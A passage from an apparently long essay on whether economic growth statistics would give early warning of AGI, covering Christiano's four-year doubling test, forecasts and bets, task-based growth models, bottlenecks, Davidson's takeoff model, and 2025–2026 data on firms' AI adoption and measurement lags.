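AI research is especially hard to value because most of its benefits come later. Christiano thought it fairly likely that some measures of output would show a fast takeoff while other plausible measures showed a slow one, depending mainly on the value assigned to AI research. He suggested valuing human intellectual work equally in every field. He also described a more generous standard, in which "alien accountants" counted all the future benefits of present work. He considered a fast takeoff fairly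 unlikely by that standard, because large investments in AI would count as output well before they paid off.

This makes the test a poor way to settle close cases. It also makes a pass weaker evidence that governments and companies would have warning, since they do not see the aliens' accounts.

### Catastrophe without prior growth

The test assumes that world output eventually doubles in a year. On Yudkowsky's main forecast, people die before any such year appears in the statistics. He told Christiano that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come first. In their published transcript, he calls this conclusion "massively overdetermined". If it doesn't count, his forecast includes no one-year doubling, and the test has no result.

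Either way, the test could not confirm Yudkowsky's forecast before the world ended. Even a four-year doubling that came first would be too late to serve as a warning if the point of no return had passed before growth accelerated.

Christiano tried to find a bet that could pay out earlier. He put the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%, provided that he and Yudkowsky both thought the growth came from automation. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by 46%, much less than a doubling. Yudkowsky could win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano still found the bet unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

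### Short timelines

Even perfectly smooth progress can fail the test if it happens quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author of the AI Impacts search, argued this in the discussion after the 2021 debate. If human-level AGI arrives in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should be doubling in 2029, should have doubled over 2025–2028, and should probably have been accelerating when Kokotajlo wrote. He saw no sign of that acceleration.

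The growth needed to complete that doubling by the end of 2028 has risen since then. If world output grew by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028.

People who agree that short timelines conflict with slow takeoff can still draw different conclusions. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra mostly took the lack of acceleration as evidence that AGI was more than ten years away, while Kokotajlo mostly took it as evidence that takeoff would be fast. He also understood Christiano to think that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

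The two-part economy can fail the test without any jump in technology. Suppose AI's output has tripled every year for four years when a system appears that can double world output within a year. AI is then only 7% of the economy, and total output has grown by about a fifth since the start. The economy fails the test, even though every system until then may have been only a little better than the last. A failure would therefore leave it unclear whether AI had improved abruptly or just too quickly for the economy to keep up. This makes little difference to the economic-warning argument, since the warning would be short in both cases.

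### Stated probabilities

During the 2021 debate, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test, at about 30%. In his later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50%. That brought him closer to Yudkowsky on the test but not on how abrupt takeoff would be. Almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff now came from scenarios that narrowly fail the test, while his probability for much more abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%. The two-part economy passes the test when AI's growth factor is 3 but fails when it is only slightly higher, at 3.3.

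Kokotajlo at first gave a 70% chance of a fast takeoff in the ordinary sense of the words, and then about 85% under Christiano's definition. He credited the difference to an argument by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of meeting the test far below 30%, because so many things have to go right:

- The technology must allow AI that is powerful enough to double the economy but does not end the world.
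- That AI must not lead to superintelligence in under four years.
- Superintelligence must not arrive by some other route within those years.
- Researchers must choose to build the weaker AI.
- Businesses must apply it across much of the economy.
- Regulators must let them.

If these six conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance, all of them would hold only 26% of the time. To reach Christiano's original 70%, each would need a chance of about 94%. But they are not independent, because AI that could double world output would give researchers, businesses and governments strong reasons to use it. The chance of meeting all six is therefore higher than multiplication suggests. The conditions about time are harder to dismiss, because commercial interest cannot extend the time available to four years.

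In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in about September 2024, one participant was open to betting at two to one that Christiano's central predictions, including the doubling test, would be wrong. If the participant was offering those odds, they imply at least a two-in-three chance that the test fails. The participant reasoned that AI developers were scaling up their systems much faster than those systems were producing economic value, and that automating AI research would widen the gap.

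In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson instead estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. If it took less than three years, a four-year doubling would be unlikely unless growth had already risen before AI could automate 20% of the tasks.

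Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more evenly divided. In April 2025, the 221 people forecasting on *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) collectively gave a 57% chance that the test would be met, and the figure was the same that September. On *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 people gave a 61% chance that the eight-year doubling would come first. The two-part economy suggests that the eight-year version is harder to pass, so the forecasters either had a different growth path in mind or treated the two versions as nearly equivalent.

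Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and in October 2025 the community put the chance at 43%. The 57% chance that a four-year doubling comes first is consistent with this only if it includes doublings after 2050 or excludes futures with no explosive growth. The two groups of forecasters may also have disagreed.

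These forecasts don't settle whether the growth would come before AGI, because the doubling test compares two periods of growth regardless of when AGI arrives. Output could double over four years after AGI existed, while people and machines built the factories and power stations it needed. The test would count that as a slow takeoff, but the growth would come too late to be a warning of AGI. A forecast alongside Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) suggests that this order is possible. In October 2025, the median of 65 forecasters put the first year of 25% growth in world output about 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from 1.6 years before it to 13.7 years after.

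## How much output partial automation can add

Whether growth takes off before or after AGI depends on how much an economy gains when machines take over only part of its work. Economists study this with task models, which treat production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. AI raises output by making some of these tasks cheaper.

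### Small savings

Suppose a task accounts for a share s of the economy's costs, and AI lowers the cost of that task by a proportion c. The economy can now produce its old output with s × c fewer resources, and it can use the resources it has freed to produce more. Therefore

gain in output ≈ s × c,

added up over every task that AI affects. This is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds for small savings in an efficient economy where doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

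Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, give an example. Labour accounts for 60% of costs. AI can help with 30% of the work people do, people use it in 40% of those cases, and it makes each case about 36% cheaper, which is 0.45 in natural logarithms. The gain in productivity is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3%.

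Economists can apply the theorem and still disagree widely about the inputs. Daron Acemoglu, the economist whose work made this method popular for AI, projects a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points per year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's rate.

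### Large savings and bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when cost savings are large, because spending shifts as prices fall. The shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps a little, but the scarce tasks still limit total output. Some economists call these bottleneck tasks weak links.

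Imagine an economy in which people do everything and each task yields one unit of work. AI then does a fraction f of the tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts, and the workers it displaces spread themselves evenly over the rest. Each remaining task now has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers. With fixed proportions, output rises by the same factor:

1/(1 − f).

When σ is 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y, where y is the amount of work done on each task. The free tasks contribute nothing to that average, because their y is unlimited. The others make up a share 1 − f of all tasks, and each contributes 1 − f. The average is therefore (1 − f)², and output rises by a factor of

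1/(1 − f)².

One factor of 1/(1 − f) comes from the extra workers, and the other from the abundance of free work around them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the general formula in a richer model, raising 1/(1 − f) to the power 1/(1 − σ).

If displaced workers stay idle, the economy loses the first of these factors. The table shows output in each case as a multiple of its old level.

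| Share of tasks AI does for nothing | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0, workers stay idle | σ = 0.5, workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers don't move between jobs, AI could do 90% of the work without raising output. Unemployment would be enormous, so AI's effects would appear in job figures but not in GDP.

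Production also requires buildings and machines, and the gains are smaller if their number stays the same. Jones and Tonetti consider an AI with unlimited productivity that does half of all labour, worth a third of GDP. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises by 50% when σ is 0.5 and by a little under 20% when σ is 0.3. If they move to the remaining jobs without additional machinery, output doubles when σ is 0.5, whereas it quadruples in the simpler model, where labour is the only input. Unlimited productivity in software alone, which is about 2% of GDP, would raise output by only about 2%.

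The choice of σ therefore matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because most studies find that machinery and labour as a whole are poor substitutes, and they argue that tasks must be even poorer substitutes. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This fits a σ below 1, because people then spend a smaller share of their money on something as it becomes abundant. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that some estimates exceed 1. Above 1, bottlenecks disappear, and unlimited productivity in a single task would make output infinite.

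### How fast automation has to go

Christiano's test for slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years, which means growing by 19% a year. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, AI would have to each year take over 16% of the work people still do when σ is 0, or about 8% when σ is 0.5. Starting from no automation, AI would be doing half of all tasks after four years if σ is 0, and 29% if σ is 0.5.

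Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year since 1950, compared with 4.2% in computer manufacturing. Even the easier target is about five times the general rate and twice the rate in computer manufacturing. These estimates are rough, because they asked ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. One of their main results is that machines improve at their tasks much faster than people improve at theirs. If the true automation rate was half as high, that result would nearly disappear for business as a whole.

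The formulas also assume that work becomes free as soon as AI takes it over. Firms usually switch to a machine when it becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. Most of the gain comes later, as the machine improves in ways the worker would not have, so the number of automated tasks can rise well before output does. Even so, Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950.

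### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson estimated the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks with a model that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2023. The model weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. It assumes AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations that prioritised it could make the necessary changes within a year.

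Davidson valued the starting point, when AI would be doing a fifth of workers' work, at about $10 trillion a year. World output was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it went to workers. The calculation applies Hulten's theorem and assumes that AI saves 100% of the labor cost of the work it takes over.

He then asked how much more "effective compute" it would take to train the second AI than the first. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation counts as a doubling. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Developers can close this gap through better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets:

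effective compute = algorithm quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

In a simple calculation that assumes people do all the research, effective compute roughly triples every year, which would close the gap in about eight years. Accounting more fully for the obstacles to human research raises the estimate to twelve years. But AI would also do some of the research and increase the money available for training, and including these effects lowers the best-guess estimate to about five years.

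Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs. The median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve and a half years. The median is lower than the best guess partly because a very large gap is impossible if AGI turns out to be easy to train. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median further.

The result depends mostly on the size of the gap, how much training budgets can grow, and how much AI contributes to research. In the fastest runs, either the gap is small and a developer crosses much of it by spending more, or AI is already doing a lot of the research when the crossing begins. Davidson warned that the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. The model therefore describes what AI could do, and the economy might use only part of that in three years.

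Later models have tended to predict faster growth. Epoch AI, the research group that programmed Davidson's model, has since built another, called GATE. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that GATE produced surges in growth more easily than expected and justified much larger investments in AI. Davidson has also worked with Anton Korinek and two other co-authors on a model in which automated research causes explosive acceleration.

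The starting point has also changed. Davidson inferred from AI's market value that it could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14% of the work people do, though people use it in only about a tenth of those cases. Their standard is looser than Davidson's because it includes AI that helps with work without automating it.

### A capabilities explosion with single-digit growth

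Unlike many people who expect modest growth, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, without calling it a forecast.

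That would still be a huge change. An economy growing at 4.7% doubles in 15 years, while one growing at 16.6% grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that people would predict slower growth if they first asked themselves how rich they expect to be in 15 years. That question is a useful check on intuition, but it gives no reason why a tenfold increase couldn't happen.

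Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on the things AI automates. They must not shift it towards personal services, scarce materials or other goods that still depend on human work.
- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
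- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the value it creates.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition about spending is a form of the bottleneck argument. As automated goods become cheap, most of the economy's costs come from work that hasn't been automated, so further progress in AI adds less to output.

The condition about buyers has a long history. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass production must eventually decline under automation because workers are also the customers. But income that workers lose can go to the owners of machines, who may spend or invest it. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is about the same as it would be without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Their model doesn't include the possibility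 that displaced workers cut spending and cause a slump, so its results don't rule out Ford's worry.

Moll has bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill wins $40,000 for a charity if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% in a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll wins $10,000. The 15% is measured from the highest level output per person had reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession alone doesn't count. Three other people made similar bets at the same odds, bringing the total stakes to $300,000.

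At four-to-one odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Presumably MacAskill thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. The bet doesn't test the 4–5% baseline, because Moll would also win if growth reached 14%.

### The case for explosive growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory prevents an explosion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in 2025, explain how one could happen. At present, a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers to use them. If machines could do everything workers do, output would be

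Y = A·K + B·L,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. Machines can now build more machines without waiting for people. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of about

s·A − d

once machines produce nearly everything. For example, if each machine produces half its own value in a year, the economy reinvests 40% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out, growth is 15% a year. It would continue at that rate without any new inventions. If the machines also became more productive, growth would keep accelerating.

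Land and natural resources would slow this process. Suppose they account for 5% of costs, slightly more than they do now, and the economy can partly substitute machines for them. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula, long-run growth would then be 20 times the rate of technological improvement, compared with about one and a half times before automation. Technology that improves by 1% a year would produce growth of 20% instead of about 1.5%.

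Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough for a dramatic acceleration, even if AI does not automate research. This casts doubt on one of Moll and Imas's conditions. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. Automating research may still affect the timing, because growth above 10% within 15 years probably requires faster invention than people could manage alone.

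The larger disagreement is about how soon machines could replace nearly all labour. AGI alone would not meet Trammell and Korinek's condition, because people or robots would still have to lay bricks, repair pipes and assemble the machines. The paper gives no dates or probabilities. It argues that if full automation is possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable, whether or not economic data suggest it is close.

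### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's economists illustrated the range of outcomes with three scenarios for the United States up to the start of 2030, but did not assign them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost in each case | 26% | 36% | 55% |
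| Output compared with a future without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does only 30% of the work people used to do, but growth still exceeds 15%. Hulten's theorem implies a productivity gain of about 14%. Higher profits also attract investment, which leaves the country with 56% more machinery and other capital than it would otherwise have had. Most of the increase happens in the last two years. Partial automation can therefore produce very fast growth for a while if it happens quickly enough, and growth at this rate would win MacAskill his bet.

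This scenario would be a poor early warning of AGI, though, because Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes its AI as outperforming people at the vast majority of knowledge work and probably improving itself. In the substantial scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge work, and growth reaches 5.4%. That is not far above the 4.7% the United States recorded in 1999, during the dot-com boom, so many observers could take it for another investment boom.

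The model probably understates how much AI could advance technology. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the model, new ideas do not lead to further automation, and robotics does not progress rapidly. Some of the economists who reviewed it thought it might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

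### Why growth accelerates late

If AI takes over 2% of all tasks every year, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and σ is 0.5, the complementary-task formula gives growth of 4% in the first year. Growth is 8.5% in the year after AI reaches half of all tasks, 23% after it reaches 80%, and 56% after 90%. Growth reaches the 19% needed for a four-year doubling only when AI does about three quarters of all tasks, or about seven eighths with fixed proportions.

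This happens because each new 2% is a larger share of the remaining work. The first 2% frees one worker in fifty, but once 90% is automated, the next 2% frees one in five. A steady advance in AI therefore improves the economy only modestly for decades, and most of the acceleration comes near the end.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same pattern. If automation continues roughly as it has in American business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% by 2075. They ran this simulation three times: once with machines eventually doing every task, once with a few tasks always needing people, and once in between. Growth ultimately explodes in the first case and falls to a very low rate in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics from those decades couldn't be used to predict the outcome.

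In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti labelled their figures preliminary, and *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response, gives the fastest case as 13% by 2040. The response predicts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to assume. The disagreement is mainly about speed. The argument that the economy will give warning of AGI is stronger if the response is right about growth but AGI still takes until the 2040s.

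Bottlenecks may also delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until the vast majority of the economy's weak links are automated, whereas breaking a single link can do great harm. For example, a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A shortage of electricians or nurses could hold down growth for years without delaying such an attack.

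## Delays and gaps between working systems and measured output

Bottleneck tasks limit how much output AI can add. Even a large gain appears in the statistics only after firms have adopted the technology and officials have counted the results, and AGI could arrive in the meantime.

Let G be the number of years between the first AI that could do a great deal of valuable work and AGI. As before, a is the adoption lag and d the delay in publishing and interpreting the figures. A signpost is a measurable economic quantity that people propose as evidence of how near AGI is. It gives warning only if

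G > a + d.

The difference between the two sides is the length of the warning.

| Total lag, a + d | AGI follows after 2 years | AGI follows after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | The sign appears as AGI arrives | 8 years of warning |
| 5 years | The sign appears 3 years too late | 5 years of warning |
| 15 years | The sign appears 13 years too late | The sign appears 5 years too late |

Faster AI progress can eliminate the economic warning of AGI even if firms also adopt AI faster. Suppose AGI arrives ten years after useful AI, adoption takes five years, and economic statistics take another year to show the effect. That leaves four years of warning. If AI development and adoption were both five times as fast, AGI would arrive after two years and adoption would take one. The statistics would still take a year, leaving no warning.

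A year is a reasonable guess for d. The first estimate of American output appears about a month after each quarter ends, but later revisions can change what the figures mean. In February 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Output had kept growing, so workers must have been more productive than the old figures implied. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI's effect on productivity was becoming visible. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas also changed his reading of the national data after a large upward revision. More detailed figures take longer. The Census Bureau's broad survey of the 2024 economy appeared in late November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

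### The electric factory

The adoption lag can be much longer. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on the history website HNN. The article draws on "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper in which the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

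A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts running at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater output from the same labour and capital mattered more.

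David argued that the delay occurred because the old factories still worked, which made replacing them unprofitable. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing only around 1920 and that the transition was not complete until the 1940s. David found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s.

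A forty-year lag would make output useless as a warning of AGI under almost any forecast. AI should spread faster because it runs on computers and networks that most firms already have, and firms don't have to rebuild their premises to use it. But they may still have to reorganise. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) makes this point about personal computers, which were widespread for years before productivity growth picked up. Much of the revival in American productivity growth in the 1990s came from retailers, which used computers to change how they moved and stocked goods.

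### Why productivity can dip first

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It takes five of them off their usual jobs for two years to redesign its work around AI, and annual output falls to $9.5 million. The firm still employs 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the five are building something valuable. In the third year they return to their usual jobs, the new methods make everyone 8% more productive, and output rises to $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by about 14% that year, nearly twice the true improvement.

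*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes how official figures first understate productivity growth, because they leave out much of firms' investment in new methods, skills and other intangible assets. Later the figures overstate it, because those assets produce output without being counted as inputs. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors included the missing investment, their estimate of American productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They thought AI's share of the effect was small but growing.

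The gap widened by about 4% over those thirteen years, or 0.3% a year, which gives a rough idea of how much growth a J-curve can conceal. An error of that size could obscure a rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2%, but not the 19% annual growth that doubles output in four years. The effect could be larger for AI, which may require more reorganisation than earlier software did.

The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret during the dip. Firms may be investing in changes that will pay off later, or AI may not be very useful to them, and the figures alone cannot show which. Fortune quotes the economist Torsten Slok as saying "Maybe not" on whether a J-curve explains AI's absence from the national data.

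### Regulation

Yudkowsky expected governments to hold back AI's effect on the economy. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that governments rather than inventors already set the pace in much of the economy. He attributed nearly all of the delay in vaccines to "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". He thought regulation also accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and stopped people from building houses. If governments badly wanted to double output, he said, they could open their borders and allow more building. Since they don't, he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too.

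He thought only an AI nearly able to end the world could get past such obstacles. In his example, a company has technology good enough for a true self-driving car. Regulators would have approved the car for sale a few years later, but the same technology ends the world first. He did expect that AI might earn a lot in lightly regulated fields such as programming.

Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued about how much of the economy this leaves open. Christiano said AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He accepted that some places might refuse to build them but thought the whole world probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano thought self-driving cars would probably be in wide use long before the end, so the important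 question was whether their makers could add the latest improvements to cars already on the road.

Regulation would have to cover most of the economy to keep growth ordinary. If AI added 20 percentage points to annual growth wherever regulators allowed it, they would have to keep it out of nine tenths of the economy to hold the extra growth in total output to two points. Falling prices might later reduce the share of spending that goes to the industries open to AI, but that would be a bottleneck, not a regulatory delay. Countries would also have to maintain their restrictions while they saw rivals getting richer. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the industries he named, such as medicine and housing, and weaker as a forecast for the whole world.

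### Shorter product cycles

Daniel Kokotajlo thought that a lag of several years between demonstrating a technology and deploying it worldwide could keep economic growth normal until after the point of no return. By his account, Christiano replied that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy an AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a much better one. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful, but they did not significantly change his mind.

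Christiano's reply is plausible for software, which a company can update for all its customers at once. His 2018 essay also predicted that deployment would get faster as AI became more capable. But if developers can release a better product every few months, they may also reach AGI sooner. The reply therefore succeeds only if adoption speeds up more than progress towards AGI does, and by enough to make up for the fixed delay in the figures.

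### How far adoption had gone by 2026

Estimates of how many people and firms use AI vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were at firms that used AI in some form. These figures can all be roughly true because fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers and are the most likely to use AI.

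The best evidence on the speed of adoption comes from the Census Bureau, which regularly surveys American businesses. In September 2023, 3.7% of them had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so answers from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

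Adoption has run slightly ahead of firms' plans. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20–23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are moving faster. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. The bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions to comply with an executive order, which could disrupt the series again.

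New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate:

p/(1 − p) = C·e^(bt),

where p is the share of firms using the technology, t is time in years, and C and b are constants. The Census figures from November 2025 to October 2026 imply that b is about 0.5. If that continued, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. Less than a year of data can't support a precise forecast, but this would be several times as fast as electricity.

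Spending records suggest that some firms are further along in adopting AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure excludes free tools, but Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses.

In all these numbers, a firm that uses AI only occasionally counts as an adopter. According to Allen, only 12% of workers used generative AI at work every day in November 2025. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of users had it assist with tasks but never take them over.

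Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. That is under 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what they achieved in that time, their total output would rise by less than 4%. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

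Later research found similar results, although AI improved a great deal during 2026. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) described adoption at American firms as widespread but shallow, with measured productivity gains smaller than executives perceived. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), whose analysis mostly dates from June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

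Christiano was therefore right to expect AI to reach customers much faster than earlier technologies did. Getting firms to use it for a large part of their work is the slow step, and shorter development cycles do less to speed that up. A firm can get access to a better model overnight, but it still has to decide which jobs to give the model and who will be responsible for its mistakes.

The figures also support Yudkowsky's expectation of slow absorption but don't fit his explanation very well. The St. Louis Fed ranks finance and insurance, a heavily regulated sector, just behind the information sector in AI adoption. In the Census data, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than in the economy as a whole. Regulation doesn't stop firms from using AI to write reports or handle paperwork. These surveys don't measure how many drugs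 or medical devices would reach patients sooner if approval were faster, so his point about vaccines still stands.

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits might never appear in output figures, even if people use it widely. GDP counts goods and services mainly at the prices people pay for them. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, they still get a will, but GDP is $500 lower until the lawyer finds other work or the client spends the money on something else.

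Prices can also understate the value of AI that people do pay for. Yudkowsky pointed out that when several companies sell similar coding tools, competition may hold their earnings far below the value the tools create, and customers keep the difference. Some of that value will raise output elsewhere, for example when a cheaper tool helps a firm write more software, but the rest won't show up in measured output.

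Economists can estimate these benefits by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month. If 100 million people would each want $50 a month to go without a free chatbot, it provides benefits worth $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of American GDP. But people may give unreliable answers to hypothetical questions. They would also demand far more than the market price to give up clean water or electricity, so counting this extra benefit only for digital services would exaggerate their importance.

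Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks GDP will miss a large part of AI's impact for years. In *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), he argues that AI will greatly improve health care, education and professional services without official figures recording the improvement. For instance, a patient might get a better diagnosis for the same fee. Spence said people will know that something important has happened, "but we won't have data that proves it".

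He compares this to computers, since $1,500 now buys a far better machine than it did twenty years ago. Statisticians can sometimes correct the problem. American officials adjust computer prices for quality, and calculate that the price of a computer of given quality fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. Adjusting the price of a medical consultation or a lesson is much harder, because nobody agrees on how to measure its quality. Diane Coyle, an economist who studies measurement, wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that traditional statistics still struggle with the older digital economy, and that GDP is at best a lagging indicator of structural change.

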